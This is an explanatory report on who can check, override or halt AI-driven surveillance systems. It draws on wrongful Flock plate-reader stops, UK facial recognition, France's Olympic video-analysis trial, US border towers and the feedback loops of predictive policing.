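# Human oversight of AI-directed surveillance: who can review, interrupt or override a system that selects which people and places to watch

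## How software comes to choose who is watched, and where people can step in

In AI-directed surveillance, software makes the first choice of which people, vehicles, places or camera views deserve attention. This step is called selection. A network of roadside cameras reads every passing license plate and picks out the few that police want. A facial recognition van compares each passer-by with a list of wanted faces. Other programs turn cameras towards whatever they classify as unusual, or mark the streets that a patrol should visit next. Agencies automate selection because nobody could look at everything the cameras capture. Police in the UK scanned 8.6 million faces with live cameras in a single year, up from 4.7 million the year before, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*.

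The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Who oversees those selections, and how late in the process they become involved, varies a great deal.

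### From a lost plate to a police stop

In June 2026 a license plate went missing from a Jaguar Land Rover vehicle at a photo shoot in Los Angeles. It was a New Jersey manufacturer's plate, 34 03 DTM, a type on which the second pair of digits is much smaller than the other characters. According to the police chief of Plymouth, Minnesota, in CBS News' *Flock cameras wrongly flag plates as stolen, lead to police stop* (2026), a California agency left out the small digits and entered the plate as 34DTM on June 24. The entry went into the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), the FBI database that police across the United States share. Flock Safety, whose plate-reading cameras serve more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies, uses NCIC entries as a watchlist, the set of people or vehicles that police tell a system to look for.

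At about 11:52 on June 28, a Flock camera in Plymouth photographed a Range Rover from Jaguar Land Rover's press fleet with the plate 34 10 DTM. The software matched the plate to the entry and sent an officer an alert, which is a message that the system has selected something.

Before acting on the alert, the officer ran 34DTM through NCIC and found a record of a lost manufacturer's plate from Los Angeles, according to Plymouth Police Department's *Incident Report* (2026). This check was almost certain to confirm the alert, because it searched for the same five characters in the database that had produced it. The camera's photograph was better evidence. Joel Feder, the motoring journalist who was driving, writes in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over 'Stolen' Plates* that it clearly showed 34 10 DTM when he saw it on an officer's phone after the stop. By then, four police cars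 had boxed him in outside a department store, and officers had ordered him and his wife out of the car and patted him down. The officers understood the plate only after a phone call to the manufacturer. They cleared the scene at 13:13, about 80 minutes after the alert.

Feder at first thought that the software had failed to register the small digits. He gave a different account in The Drive's *Flock's CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*, an interview with Flock's founder, Garrett Langley. There he said that the camera had picked up the 10, but the software was searching for 34DTM and had no instruction to take extra characters into account. Langley agrees that the system did not misread the plate. By this account, the mistakes were human, one made at a keyboard in California and the other by someone looking at a photograph in Minnesota. That slightly understates the software's role,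 because somebody at the company either decided that a plate with extra characters should count as a match or never considered the question.

### The chain from watchlist to record

Most automated surveillance follows the same steps as the Plymouth stop. *Terminology* (2022), from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, sets out the official terms for these steps in live facial recognition.

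People set the rules before the software runs. An authorizing officer, usually a superintendent or above, approves each deployment and, under the College of Policing's *Watchlist* guidance, the criteria for who goes on the list. The rules also include a threshold, the score at which the software should raise an alert.

The software then scores what it detects. A facial recognition program converts each face into a template, a numerical description of its features, and measures how closely it matches the templates on the watchlist. British Transport Police, who cover the railways, give their threshold as 0.64 in *Frequently asked questions*. A plate reader scores each character. In Langley's example, if Flock's software has 99% confidence in every letter on a plate except the last, and 80% in that one, it stores the image but sends no alert. A false alert is one about a person, object or event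 that is not what the system identified it as. A missed case is something the system should have selected but did not, so no reviewer sees it. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but increases missed cases. Changing it would not have helped Feder, because the plate did contain the five characters on the watchlist.

The software usually sends an alert to a phone or a patrol-car screen. Some systems instead move a camera or bring one feed to the front of a control-room display, so they start watching before anyone has approved it.

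The next step is confirmation, which the College calls adjudication: a person checks the alert before anyone acts on it. At a railway station, according to British Transport Police, an officer compares the camera image with the person walking past and decides whether to speak to them. Someone then acts, which can mean having a conversation and handing over a leaflet, or sending four cars to a parking lot.

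The record of a live facial recognition operation should cover the place, the legal basis, the make-up of the watchlist and the outcomes. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, publishes a line for each operation in *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). On January 6 in Ilford, for instance, its cameras scanned an estimated 18,285 faces in six hours, with 16,843 entries on the watchlist, and raised 12 alerts. Officers made seven arrests.

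A human is "in the loop" if nothing happens to the selected person until the human approves the selection, as in Feder's stop and the London deployments. A human is "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while the human watches and can step in. A camera that turns by itself has, at best, a human on the loop.

### Six kinds of control

People have the widest effect when they set the rules, because one decision about a watchlist governs every later match. Flock requires police forces to set their own local entries to expire, after 7, 30 or 90 days for example, and Langley would like NCIC to require the same. A forgotten entry can cause harm long after the reason for it has gone. In August 2026, police in Brookfield, Wisconsin, stopped a woman at gunpoint because staff in neighboring Milwaukee had failed to remove an alert, as FOX6 News' *Flock system mix-up leads to guns-drawn Brookfield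 traffic stop of wrong person* reported.

Between an alert and the action it prompts, a person can check the alert (confirmation) and can cancel or replace the system's selection (override). When an alert is wrong, the check protects people only if it leads to an override. In September 2026 an officer in Gunnison, Colorado, twice asked dispatch to run a plate after an alert and heard both times that there was no record of a stolen car, but still stopped a mother and two teenagers at gunpoint, according to The Denver Focal's *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint* (2026).

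Police can also override a watchlist entry. Flock lets a force "suppress" an NCIC entry that it believes is wrong or out of date, so that its own officers get no more alerts about it. Other forces still get them. Langley says this is because local decisions should stay local, but the alert came from a national list, and the Plymouth officer warned Feder that police in the next town would probably stop him again.

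Interruption means halting the system itself rather than rejecting one of its selections. People can do this at any point in the chain, and they lose the true alerts along with the false ones. The Gunnison police chose a version of this after their stop, when they quit responding to all Flock alerts.

Audits happen afterwards and depend on an audit log, a stored record of who or what made each search, selection or decision, when, and for what stated reason. The Drive's *Flock's CEO admits police abuse is a problem then defends his company* points out that Flock did not always require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, and that without it an auditor has a much harder time establishing who was using an account. Deleting records to protect privacy also limits audits. British Transport Police delete alert images within 24 hours and keep camera footage for 31 days,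 which protects travelers but leaves very little for an auditor to examine after that.

Remedy is what a wrongly selected person can obtain, such as an explanation, correction, compensation or a court ruling. Feder got an explanation on the spot, along with a case number and advice to leave the car parked. Correction was harder because only the agency that had made the entry could change it, and the people involved were not sure which agency that was. The Plymouth report names the Los Angeles police, while Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras* names the county sheriff. Pickup Truck Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026) is a first-person account by another motoring journalist, who was later stopped for 90 minutes over the same faulty entry while driving a Range Rover Sport with a different fleet plate.

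### Who holds the controls

The operator, at the screen or on the street, confirms or overrides each alert. A supervisor, such as the authorizing officer, sets the rules and can call off a deployment. An outside auditor looks for patterns that no single alert would reveal, and so needs some distance from the people who run the system. The College of Policing asks chief officers to keep oversight of facial recognition separate from operational decision makers. A court can decide whether the practice is lawful, and the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* describes a ruling in the force's favor. The supplier builds the software and so sets some rules that its customers may never see. For example, when Feder asked Langley how confident Flock's software must be before it sends an alert, Langley did not give a figure.

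Researchers outside policing divide oversight in a similar way. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which halts or corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks at results in bulk and leads to retraining or redesign. It adds a compliance layer that enforces regulations and contracts. According to the paper, a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognize that something is wrong and have the control to change it. The Plymouth officers had control and understanding at different times. Before the stop they could have called it off, but they did not know how New Jersey prints manufacturers' plates. An hour later they understood the error but had no control over the entry that caused it, which belonged to an agency in California.

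Formal authority can also go unused. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves to have been right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. Laws that require human oversight, such as the EU's AI Act, have to account for this hesitation.

### How many alerts are right

Suppose a system scans 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are wanted. It finds 90 of them. It also raises a false alert on 1 in 10,000 of the others, or about 100 people. A reviewer then checks all of the roughly 190 alerts, rejects 70% of the false ones and keeps 95% of the true ones.

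| | Wanted people | Everyone else | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned | 100 | 999,900 | |
| Alert raised | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| Alert kept after review | 85.5 | about 30 | 74% |

The share in the last column is the number of true alerts divided by all alerts, which is 90 / (90 + 100) before review and 85.5 / (85.5 + 30) after it. Even with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, more than half of the alerts are wrong before review, because people who are not wanted outnumber the wanted by about 10,000 to one. The result is very sensitive to that ratio. If the crowd contained 10 wanted people instead of 100, and everything else stayed the same, only 8% of alerts would be right before review and 22% after it.

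This reviewer also makes mistakes, letting go four or five wanted people whom the software had correctly identified. The College of Policing's definitions count an alert as false if the operator rejects it and nobody approaches the person, so the statistics would record the reviewer's mistakes as the software's.

The 70% figure assumes a level of human attention that tends to be reduced by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If a reviewer approves every alert, the share stays at the software's 47%, even though the system still has a human in the loop. Experiments have measured this bias in several professions, including radiology, where radiologists' accuracy fell when the software's suggestion was wrong.

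Some deployed systems raise far fewer false alerts than the imaginary one. The Metropolitan Police count 12 false alerts among more than three million faces scanned in a year. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives 10 from a similar number, a rate of 0.0003%. At the police's rate of about 1 in 250,000, the crowd of a million would produce four false alerts, and 96% of all alerts would be correct before anybody reviewed them.

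Even so, a system with a low false alert rate can be wrong in most of its alerts when few wanted people pass the cameras. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reported that British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations over six months and got one alert, which was false. That is a lower rate of false alerts per face scanned than the Metropolitan Police's. Part of the reason there were no correct alerts is probably that the pilot's watchlist held only people of interest to British Transport Police. It is unknown whether any of them passed the cameras unnoticed.

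The worked example has the same gap. The reviewer can only confirm or override the software's selections, so even a more careful review would not find the 10 wanted people the software missed. To count missed cases, police have to put known faces in front of the system. The College describes a "Blue Watchlist" of officers and staff who walk through the crowd during a deployment, so that testers know how many alerts there should be. If nine out of ten set off an alert, the system has a true recognition rate of 90%. The Metropolitan Police's public table of deployments has columns for true alerts, false alerts, arrests and faces seen, but none for missed cases.

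## Cameras that pick the view: France's Olympic trial and US border towers

SNCF, the French national railway, has about 70,000 security cameras and a few dozen operators to watch them. The figures come from the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation of a trial in which software chose some of the pictures that operators saw. Nearly every feed goes unwatched at any given moment, and the operators tire quickly. Stanley (2019), in *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union, quotes security specialists at the US Justice Department who warned that most people's attention falls well below acceptable levels after 20 minutes of watching monitors.

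### Whom human operators chose to watch

Before software took on part of this work, operators decided where to point a camera. The criminologists Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong studied those decisions in *The Maximum Surveillance Society* (1999). They observed operators in three British control rooms for almost 600 hours and recorded nearly 900 occasions when operators singled people out. About nine in ten of the targets were men. Teenagers and Black people were targeted much more often than their share of the local population would predict. Only about a quarter of the targets were singled out for something they did, and for more than a third the researchers could find no obvious reason. Operators went largely by appearance, following young men who fitted their idea of a troublemaker or people who looked out of place.

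Software that reacts to events, such as a person walking onto a railway track, could in principle remove some of this prejudice. It also makes the choice of what to watch harder to study. Norris and Armstrong could sit in the room and see which screens an operator ignored, but software does not record what it left out unless somebody designs it to.

### How software picks a view

In the French trial, the supplier first trained a model on short video clips labeled with what happened in them, such as a person falling. Staff then set up each camera by choosing the events to look for, marking the relevant zone of the picture and setting a threshold, such as more than ten people at a density above five per square meter. The software analyzed the feed continuously and checked the people and objects it detected against these settings. A suitcase with nobody beside it for a minute could count as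 abandoned. When the software found a match, it stamped the feed with the time and type of event, and an alert prompted the operator to look at that camera.

Operators can dismiss a picture that turns out to show a cleaner's bucket, whether the software sends an alert like this one, brings the highest-scoring feed to the front of the display or turns and zooms a camera itself. They can't correct the software's misses in the same way, because the lack of an alert can mean either that nothing happened or that the software missed something. SNCF's operators could open any of 11,000 station cameras in the Paris region, but they had no indication of which one to open.

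An ordinary audit log records alerts and what people did about them, so it is little help in finding what the software passed over. The log would also need to include detections that fell below the threshold, with their scores, and each camera's settings at the time. It would need to include alerts the software withheld because a similar one had just gone out, and periods when a camera was off, out of position or obscured by rain. Even that log would omit a suitcase the model never detected, because there would be no score to store. To find that error, someone would have to watch a random sample of the footage without alerts, or leave a suitcase in a station and check whether the system raises an alert.

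### France: software that may only alert

French cities and transport companies had bought video analysis software before any law clearly allowed them to use it. In 2022 the CNIL, the national data protection authority, concluded that only a specific law could authorize its use for policing. Parliament passed one ahead of the Paris Olympics, and it became law on May 19, 2023. The law allowed real-time analysis of security camera footage as an experiment until March 31, 2025, but only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people.

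A decree listed the eight events that the software could look for:

- abandoned objects
- the presence or use of weapons
- people or vehicles going the wrong way
- entry into a forbidden or sensitive zone
- a person on the ground after a fall
- sudden crowd movements
- overcrowding
- fires

All of these are situations, and the law does not let the software identify the people in them. It bans facial recognition and other biometric techniques, which identify people from measurements of the body or behavior, and it bans linking the software to other files of personal data. Operators could not even use the software to find the owner of an abandoned bag.

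The law also adopts what the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on bills, called a principle of human primacy. The software may only draw attention to the listed events. An alert cannot by itself justify a decision about an individual or a prosecution, and the people who run the software must keep control of it at all times.

People at several levels could stop the French system. The prefect, who represents the state locally, had to authorize each use, for at most a month, and could suspend or end it if the reasons for it no longer applied. In May 2023 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, upheld the article allowing the trial on the condition that prefects had to end an authorization immediately once its conditions were no longer met.

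Operators could override any alert, but they could not pause the analysis on a camera that kept producing false alerts. At SNCF, an interior ministry official had to be present to switch off such a camera. The law required a way to interrupt the processing at any moment, but operators, who most often had reason to use it, could not do so themselves.

Courts could also intervene, but only if someone knew there was an authorization to challenge. The Paris police prefect signed the authorization for the start of the Olympics on July 25, 2024, the day before the opening ceremony, but did not publish it until five days later. The prefecture blamed an internal failure during a very busy period. The Comité d'évaluation concluded that the delay had weakened people's access to a judge.

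### What the operators saw

By the end of 2024 the Paris police, SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes had used the software at 33 events, on about 800 cameras in all. Wintics supplied the software to the first three, and a competitor, Videtics, supplied it to Cannes.

Neither product marked the person or object that had set off an alert. Operators were told the camera and the type of event, but had to find the reason in the picture themselves. RATP would have liked an outline around the object. SNCF preferred not to have one, so that its staff would examine the image without being influenced by the software. That is a sensible precaution against automation bias, but without an outline operators sometimes struggled to work out what an alert was about.

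The review also had more than one stage. SNCF's operators checked neighboring cameras, including ones without the software. RATP put its reviewers in a separate room, where they checked doubtful cases in pairs. They passed an alert to the security control room only if it seemed to show a real risk. The control room then decided whether to send anyone.

### Alerts and false alerts by event type

The Comité d'évaluation warns that each service defined and counted errors differently, so comparisons between services are rough. The differences between event types are large enough to remain clear despite this inconsistency.

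| Service and period | Event type | Alerts | False alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Entry into a forbidden zone | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 151 | 78% |
| RATP, Olympics | Overcrowding | 346 | 41 | 12% |
| SNCF, 56 days | Entry into a forbidden zone | 893 | 233 | 26% |
| SNCF, 56 days | Abandoned object | 629 | 423 | 67% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Overcrowding | 401 | 42 | 10% |
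| Paris police, Paralympics | Wrong way | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd movement | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The software was best at detecting events defined by geometry, such as a person crossing a line, but it still made mistakes that no human would make. It flagged people standing on a platform as being on the rails, because their head and torso could overlap the track in the flat image. On an island near the rowing venue at Vaires-sur-Marne, branches, animals and insects set off intrusion alerts.

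Abandoned objects were much harder to detect because the software had to work out whether a bag belonged to anyone nearby. During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 such alerts, of which 168 were false, mostly caused by station furniture, puddles and reflections. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 were for cleaning equipment. The remaining 21, or 8% of all the alerts, were worth an operator's time. The software also classified seated or motionless people, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects. Nobody had programmed it to look for them, but its alerts drew attention to people whom an operator in the 1990s might have followed for looking out of place.

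Fire and fall detection barely worked. The software reported headlights, illuminated signs and sunlit fountains as fires. The Paris police gave up on fall detection before operational use because the software could not tell a person from any object of similar size. In Cannes, it classified a sidewalk as a person lying down. Only Cannes tested weapon detection. At first, an outstretched arm or a person scratching their nose could set off an alert, while some police officers' guns did not. Later tests with lower cameras and better settings detected soldiers' weapons and a blunt katana that someone had won at a funfair.

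Cannes also had more alerts than its reviewers could handle. Over the 13 days of the 2024 film festival, software on 17 cameras raised 37,194 alarms, about two a minute around the clock, with one officer on each shift to review them. Officers dealt with 25,639 alarms, none of which required anyone to go to the scene. Nearly a third of the alarms got no human review, although the system's legal basis was that humans stayed in control. The city later raised the alert thresholds, which made the work manageable but, as usual with higher thresholds, meant more missed cases.

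### Few interventions, and few checks for missed cases

In June 2024 France's human rights commission, the CNCDH, warned that automation bias could lead operators to simply carry out the machine's suggestions. The trial showed little sign of this. During the Olympics, RATP's reviewers judged 1,569 alerts correct and passed 14 of them to the control room. The Paris police considered 55 of their 431 Paralympic alerts useful, but according to the Comité d'évaluation, only one police intervention would not have happened without the software. SNCF made seven interventions, including those during tests before the Games.

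These numbers are not conclusive, however, because police and staff filled the venues and stations that summer, so operators had good reason to assume somebody was already dealing with whatever the camera showed. Many correct alerts also concerned maintenance workers or harmless crowds. Operators might behave differently in a thinly staffed station in winter, where nobody else is likely to notice a person on the track.

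The trial produced even less evidence about missed cases. Counting them required people to watch all the feeds and compare their own detections with the software's, which the services rarely did. The Comité d'évaluation repeatedly asked for checks on a sample. It would also have liked staff to stage abandoned bags and intrusions, much as British police send known faces past their cameras.

Checking for missed detections can be easy, as an example from Vaires-sur-Marne shows. The software had detected two police patrols in the restricted zone, and committee members asked whether any others had been there that day. The police had not checked, but when they did, they found no others. SNCF also investigated why it had received no alert about crowding at the Gare de Lyon on July 30, 2024. It found that none of the cameras set up to detect crowding could have seen it, so the missing alert was due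 to people's choice of cameras rather than a software error.

The records covered the reviewers more fully than the software. The decree required logs of who consulted the data, when and why, which had to be kept for 12 months. It also required a register of what happened after each alert. Wintics' product could not generate that register automatically, so Paris police operators typed it into a spreadsheet while handling alerts. Officers in Cannes initially had no personal logins, which made it harder to tell who had done what. At SNCF, the system deleted the analyzed video immediately and kept only the camera, date, time and event type of each alert. This protects passengers but removes the evidence of what the software had detected and not reported.

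Even a correct alert could be left out of the written record. After the software detected someone in a closed railway tunnel, an operator confirmed it on screen and sent a security team, who wrote up the offense. Their report names the operator but not the software, on the reasoning that a human had made the detection. That follows the logic of the law, under which an alert only draws attention. But the person in the tunnel would not learn from the report that an algorithm had picked them out, so they would have no reason to question how it worked.

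### An experiment that now runs to 2030

Parliament first tried to extend the trial through an amendment to a transport security bill. The Constitutional Council struck out the amendment in April 2025 because it had no connection, even an indirect one, with the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the technology, notes in a submission on another law. The bill for the 2030 Winter Games, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2026), allows the trial to run until December 31, 2027. Senators gave it final approval on February 5, 2026.

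During the committee debate on that extension in the Assemblée nationale, one speaker expected parliament to review the results in 2028 and then either write a new law or abandon the technology if it had not proved useful. Senators voted for a second extension in May 2026. Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »* reports that the Socialist senator Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie objected that the software did not work for crowd movements and was uneven for abandoned objects. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, called it indispensable and said it only assisted operators facing many screens. Her criticism and his defence both fit the evaluation reasonably well, since the software was useful for intrusions and poor at several other tasks.

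The resulting law, known as RIPOST and dated August 18, 2026, extends the experiment to the end of 2030. It also covers buildings and other places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, so deployments are no longer limited to events such as concerts and matches. Authorizations for these sites can last three months and can be renewed while the threat persists. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) argues that this could make the surveillance almost permanent.

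The interior minister decides which sites qualify, and lawyers were still waiting for the list in early October, according to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale* (2026). The law does not cover political demonstrations. In January 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, sided with the CNIL against the city of Nice, ruling that no law authorized systematic algorithmic analysis of camera footage.

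Longer deployments might well improve the software's results, because every service in the trial found that it took time to improve the settings. They also increase the pressure to expand the list of events the software is allowed to detect. RATP staff told the Comité d'évaluation that they would like to detect fights and follow individuals without biometrics, and one wanted to find unlicensed street vendors. SNCF operators suggested an automatic search for people in real time. The committee, which also recorded the false alerts, may not assess the next stage, because La Quadrature du Net notes that it is unclear whether the committee's mandate will be renewed.

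### US border towers: software that turns the camera

The French software needed fixed cameras because its detection zones no longer matched the scene once a camera moved. On the US border, software moves the camera. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that includes the Border Patrol, operates autonomous surveillance towers that scan their surroundings with radar. When the radar detects movement, the tower turns its camera to the spot and software analyzes the image to identify people, vehicles or other items of interest. It then alerts an agent, who makes the final decision about what the item is and whether it poses a threat, according to Construction Dive's 2020 summary of CBP's description. By then, the software has already selected the movement to examine, pointed the camera and proposed a label.

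CBP wants agents to become involved late in the surveillance process. The towers serve remote areas that it would otherwise have to staff continuously, and agents can set up or take down a tower within two hours, according to Route Fifty's *CBP expands border surveillance tower network* (2020). The Markup (2024) describes a CBP presentation slide in which an unattended ground sensor alerts a tower, whose software identifies, classifies and tracks the target before handing it over to humans.

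In a French station, the feeds that the software passed over were still recorded for a time, so someone could go back to them. But when a border tower's camera follows a group of people to the east, there is no footage of the west to review unless another camera covers that side. To reveal missed cases, a log would therefore need to include the camera's direction and zoom at every moment, as well as the radar detections that the camera did not follow.

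Much also depends on how the models label what they detect. In Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026), a representative of the contractor GDIT describes models trained to tell apart a cow, a person, a person with a long rifle and a person whose backpack might be full of contraband. A camera can't show what is in a backpack, so the last label includes a suspicion that the agent has to confirm or discard. The training draws on what agents have seen at the border over the past 10 or 20 years, so the models probably recognize familiar kinds of crossing better than new ones.

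CBP is expanding the network quickly. In July 2020 it made the autonomous towers a permanent program and planned 200 of them by 2022, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP designates autonomous surveillance towers along southern border a "program of record"*. The wider program, which also includes older types of tower, now has 830 and should reach 2,300 by 2034 at a cost of about $1 billion, the digital rights group EFF (2026) reports. But Washington Technology cites several studies which found that towers alone do not increase the rate of apprehensions. An alert is of limited use if no agent is close enough to respond.

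The federal reviews that journalists and campaigners have reported deal mainly with privacy. According to The Intercept (2025), a 2014 assessment by the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, warned that border towers might record people and activities beyond the agency's authority. That risk extends to residential neighborhoods in towns such as Nogales and Calexico, where some of the towers stand. The assessment came six years before the autonomous program, when software aimed fewer of the cameras.

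More recently the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared CBP's policies for its towers with six standard privacy protections, including limits on the personal information an agency collects. The policies addressed none of the six, according to EFF. A supervisor who wanted to challenge how an agent had used a tower would therefore find little in those policies to rely on. The auditors were comparing written policies, so the result does not prove that agents misuse the footage.

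CBP's 2020 announcement leaves the final decision about what an object is to agents. It does not specify whether they can turn the camera back to something it has stopped watching, how long the tower stores records of movements it detected but did not follow, or how many of its alerts are false alarms caused by animals such as cows.

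## Predicted crime locations in Los Angeles and Plainfield

Place-based prediction software selects streets for police to visit before anybody has reported a crime there, unlike the cameras in France and on the US border, which select from what is happening in front of them. The best-known product was PredPol, which the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) helped to create and first used in its Foothill area in 2011. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Its software marked squares on a map, about 500 feet (150 meters) on each side, which police called boxes. It did not make predictions about individuals, some of which EU law now bans.

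### How crime reports became boxes

The software used three facts about each past crime: its type, place and time. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, explain the method, which resembles models of earthquakes and their aftershocks. They estimate the rate of crime in box n at time t as

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μₙ, is the box's long-term background rate, which is high if the box has had many crimes over the past year. The sum adds an amount for each earlier crime in the box, where tᵢ is the time of that crime. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω controls how quickly the effect fades. A car theft yesterday raises a box's score more than one last month, but a box with regular thefts keeps a high score even after a quiet week.

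During the trial in Los Angeles, the software recalculated these rates at 4 a.m. every day and ranked all the boxes. The top 20 in each police division went onto a map for the next shift. A ranking always has a top 20, however little crime there is, whereas a camera system sends no alerts if nothing reaches its threshold.

### What officers could do with a box they doubted

Commanders printed the map with a list of the nearest cross streets, and officers received it at roll call. The printout gave officers little information for checking a predicted location, so they had to rely on what they already knew about the area.

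Officers were free to override the software, however. Commanders encouraged them to visit the boxes when they had time between calls, and let them decide what to do there. During the trial, some patrol units in the Southwest division spent nearly 10,000 minutes in boxes, and others less than 1,000. The LAPD later described the software as part of a toolkit that local commanders could adapt. In Elgin, Illinois, a former customer, the police chief wrote in a 2019 thesis that officers routinely questioned the predictions and that many thought they could make similar ones from experience. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) quotes the thesis.

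The software's only inputs were crime records, so an officer did not correct the software by ignoring a box. The next day's map would use the same records, plus whatever police had found since.

### How a small difference in the records grows

Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. By chance, police have records of 52 crimes in North and 48 in South. Each week one patrol goes to the district with more records, and it would find five crimes in either district. To keep the example simple, police learn about crimes in no other way.

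After one week there are 57 records in North and 48 in South. After a year there are 312 in North and still 48 in South, so 87% of the recorded crime is in North, although only half of the actual crime happens there. This is a feedback loop, in which watching a place produces records that lead the system to choose it again. A supervisor who checked whether the patrols were finding crime in North would conclude every week that the software was right.

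Now suppose a commander distrusts the predictions and sends the patrol to South every fifth week.

| | North's share of records if the patrol always follows the records | North's share if the commander overrides every fifth week |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 52% | 52% |
| After 10 weeks | 68% | 61% |
| After 52 weeks | 87% | 73% |
| Long run | approaches 100% | approaches 80% |

The overrides slow the loop, but North still gets four patrols for each one in South, and all of North's old records remain. If the commander cancels every fifth patrol instead of moving it, South gains no records and its share keeps shrinking. In the Los Angeles trial, 97% of the boxes the software chose on one day appeared again the next day, and 62% were still there 30 days later. Rejecting one of them would have made little difference to the following month's maps. To repair the data, someone has to change how the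 software counts the records or regularly send patrols to places it did not choose.

### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, looked for this effect in police records from Oakland, California. Drug arrests there in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations. These had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. They estimated drug use by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland.

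They ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated rates of drug use were similar. In a second test, they assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. This widened the gap between the predicted crime rates in targeted and other places.

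The 20% was an assumption, and the study did not use any predictions that PredPol had made for a police department. Drug crime is also unusually likely to produce a loop, because police generally find it by looking for it, whereas people call them about burglaries. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler make this objection in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, arguing that software based on reports from victims can only reinforce patrols in places where people are asking for help. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, but the distinction between crimes that police find and crimes that people report is fair.

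HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), which defends the Oakland study, argues that even if the data is representative at first, it stops being so once police find additional crime in the places the algorithm selects. This claim is narrower, and the objection does not refute it. How much this effect matters depends on how many of the records come from patrols.

### An urn model and a correction

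In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used an urn of red and black balls to work out how much feedback matters. Each color stands for a district and each ball for a crime record. Every day they draw a ball at random, send the patrol to that district and put the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same color. This splits patrols in proportion to the records, which is less extreme than always patrolling the district with more records.

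The records still don't correct themselves. If crime is equal in both districts, the share of red balls settles at a random value, and its likely range depends only on the starting number of balls of each color. With 52 red and 48 black balls, the share usually ends up between about 42% and 62%. With three red and two black, it could end up at almost any value. If crime differs even slightly, the model eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime. This happens even when a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, although a proportional split would be about 48 to 52.

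Reports from the public weaken the feedback loop because they arrive whether or not police are nearby. Ensign and colleagues modeled two Oakland districts where estimated drug use would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the district with more drug use. When the model learned only from crimes that patrols discovered, it sent all of them there. When reported and discovered crimes counted equally, their formula gave about 60%, slightly above the justified share. The 60% figure assumes that people report crime at the same rate everywhere. In a simulation of PredPol itself, the software remained prone to runaway feedback even with many public reports.

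They also propose a correction that works without access to the software's code. If police spend 90% of their time in district A and 10% in district B, the department discards 90% of the crimes that patrols discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. If both districts have equal crime, A then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 of the discoveries and B contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so A is no longer overrepresented in the records. A department could also keep every discovery but give it less weight the more often police patrol the area. Neither method would change how reports from the public are counted. In the simulations, PredPol's predictions then fluctuated around the correct split between districts.

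To use this correction, a department needs to know which crimes its patrols discovered and how often they went to each place. The correction also depends on reported crime reflecting actual crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it might not work if residents of one district are less willing to call the police.

### Evidence from the street

The Los Angeles trial is the best evidence in PredPol's favor. It covered three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the algorithm and a human crime analyst separately chose boxes for the same shifts, and officers received one of the two sets at random. The two maps looked the same, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds.

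The algorithm predicted crime better than the analyst did. In the Southwest division, on days when officers did not have the algorithm's map, 4.7% of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles took place inside its boxes. The analyst's boxes contained 2.1% on comparable days, and randomly placed boxes would have contained about 1%.

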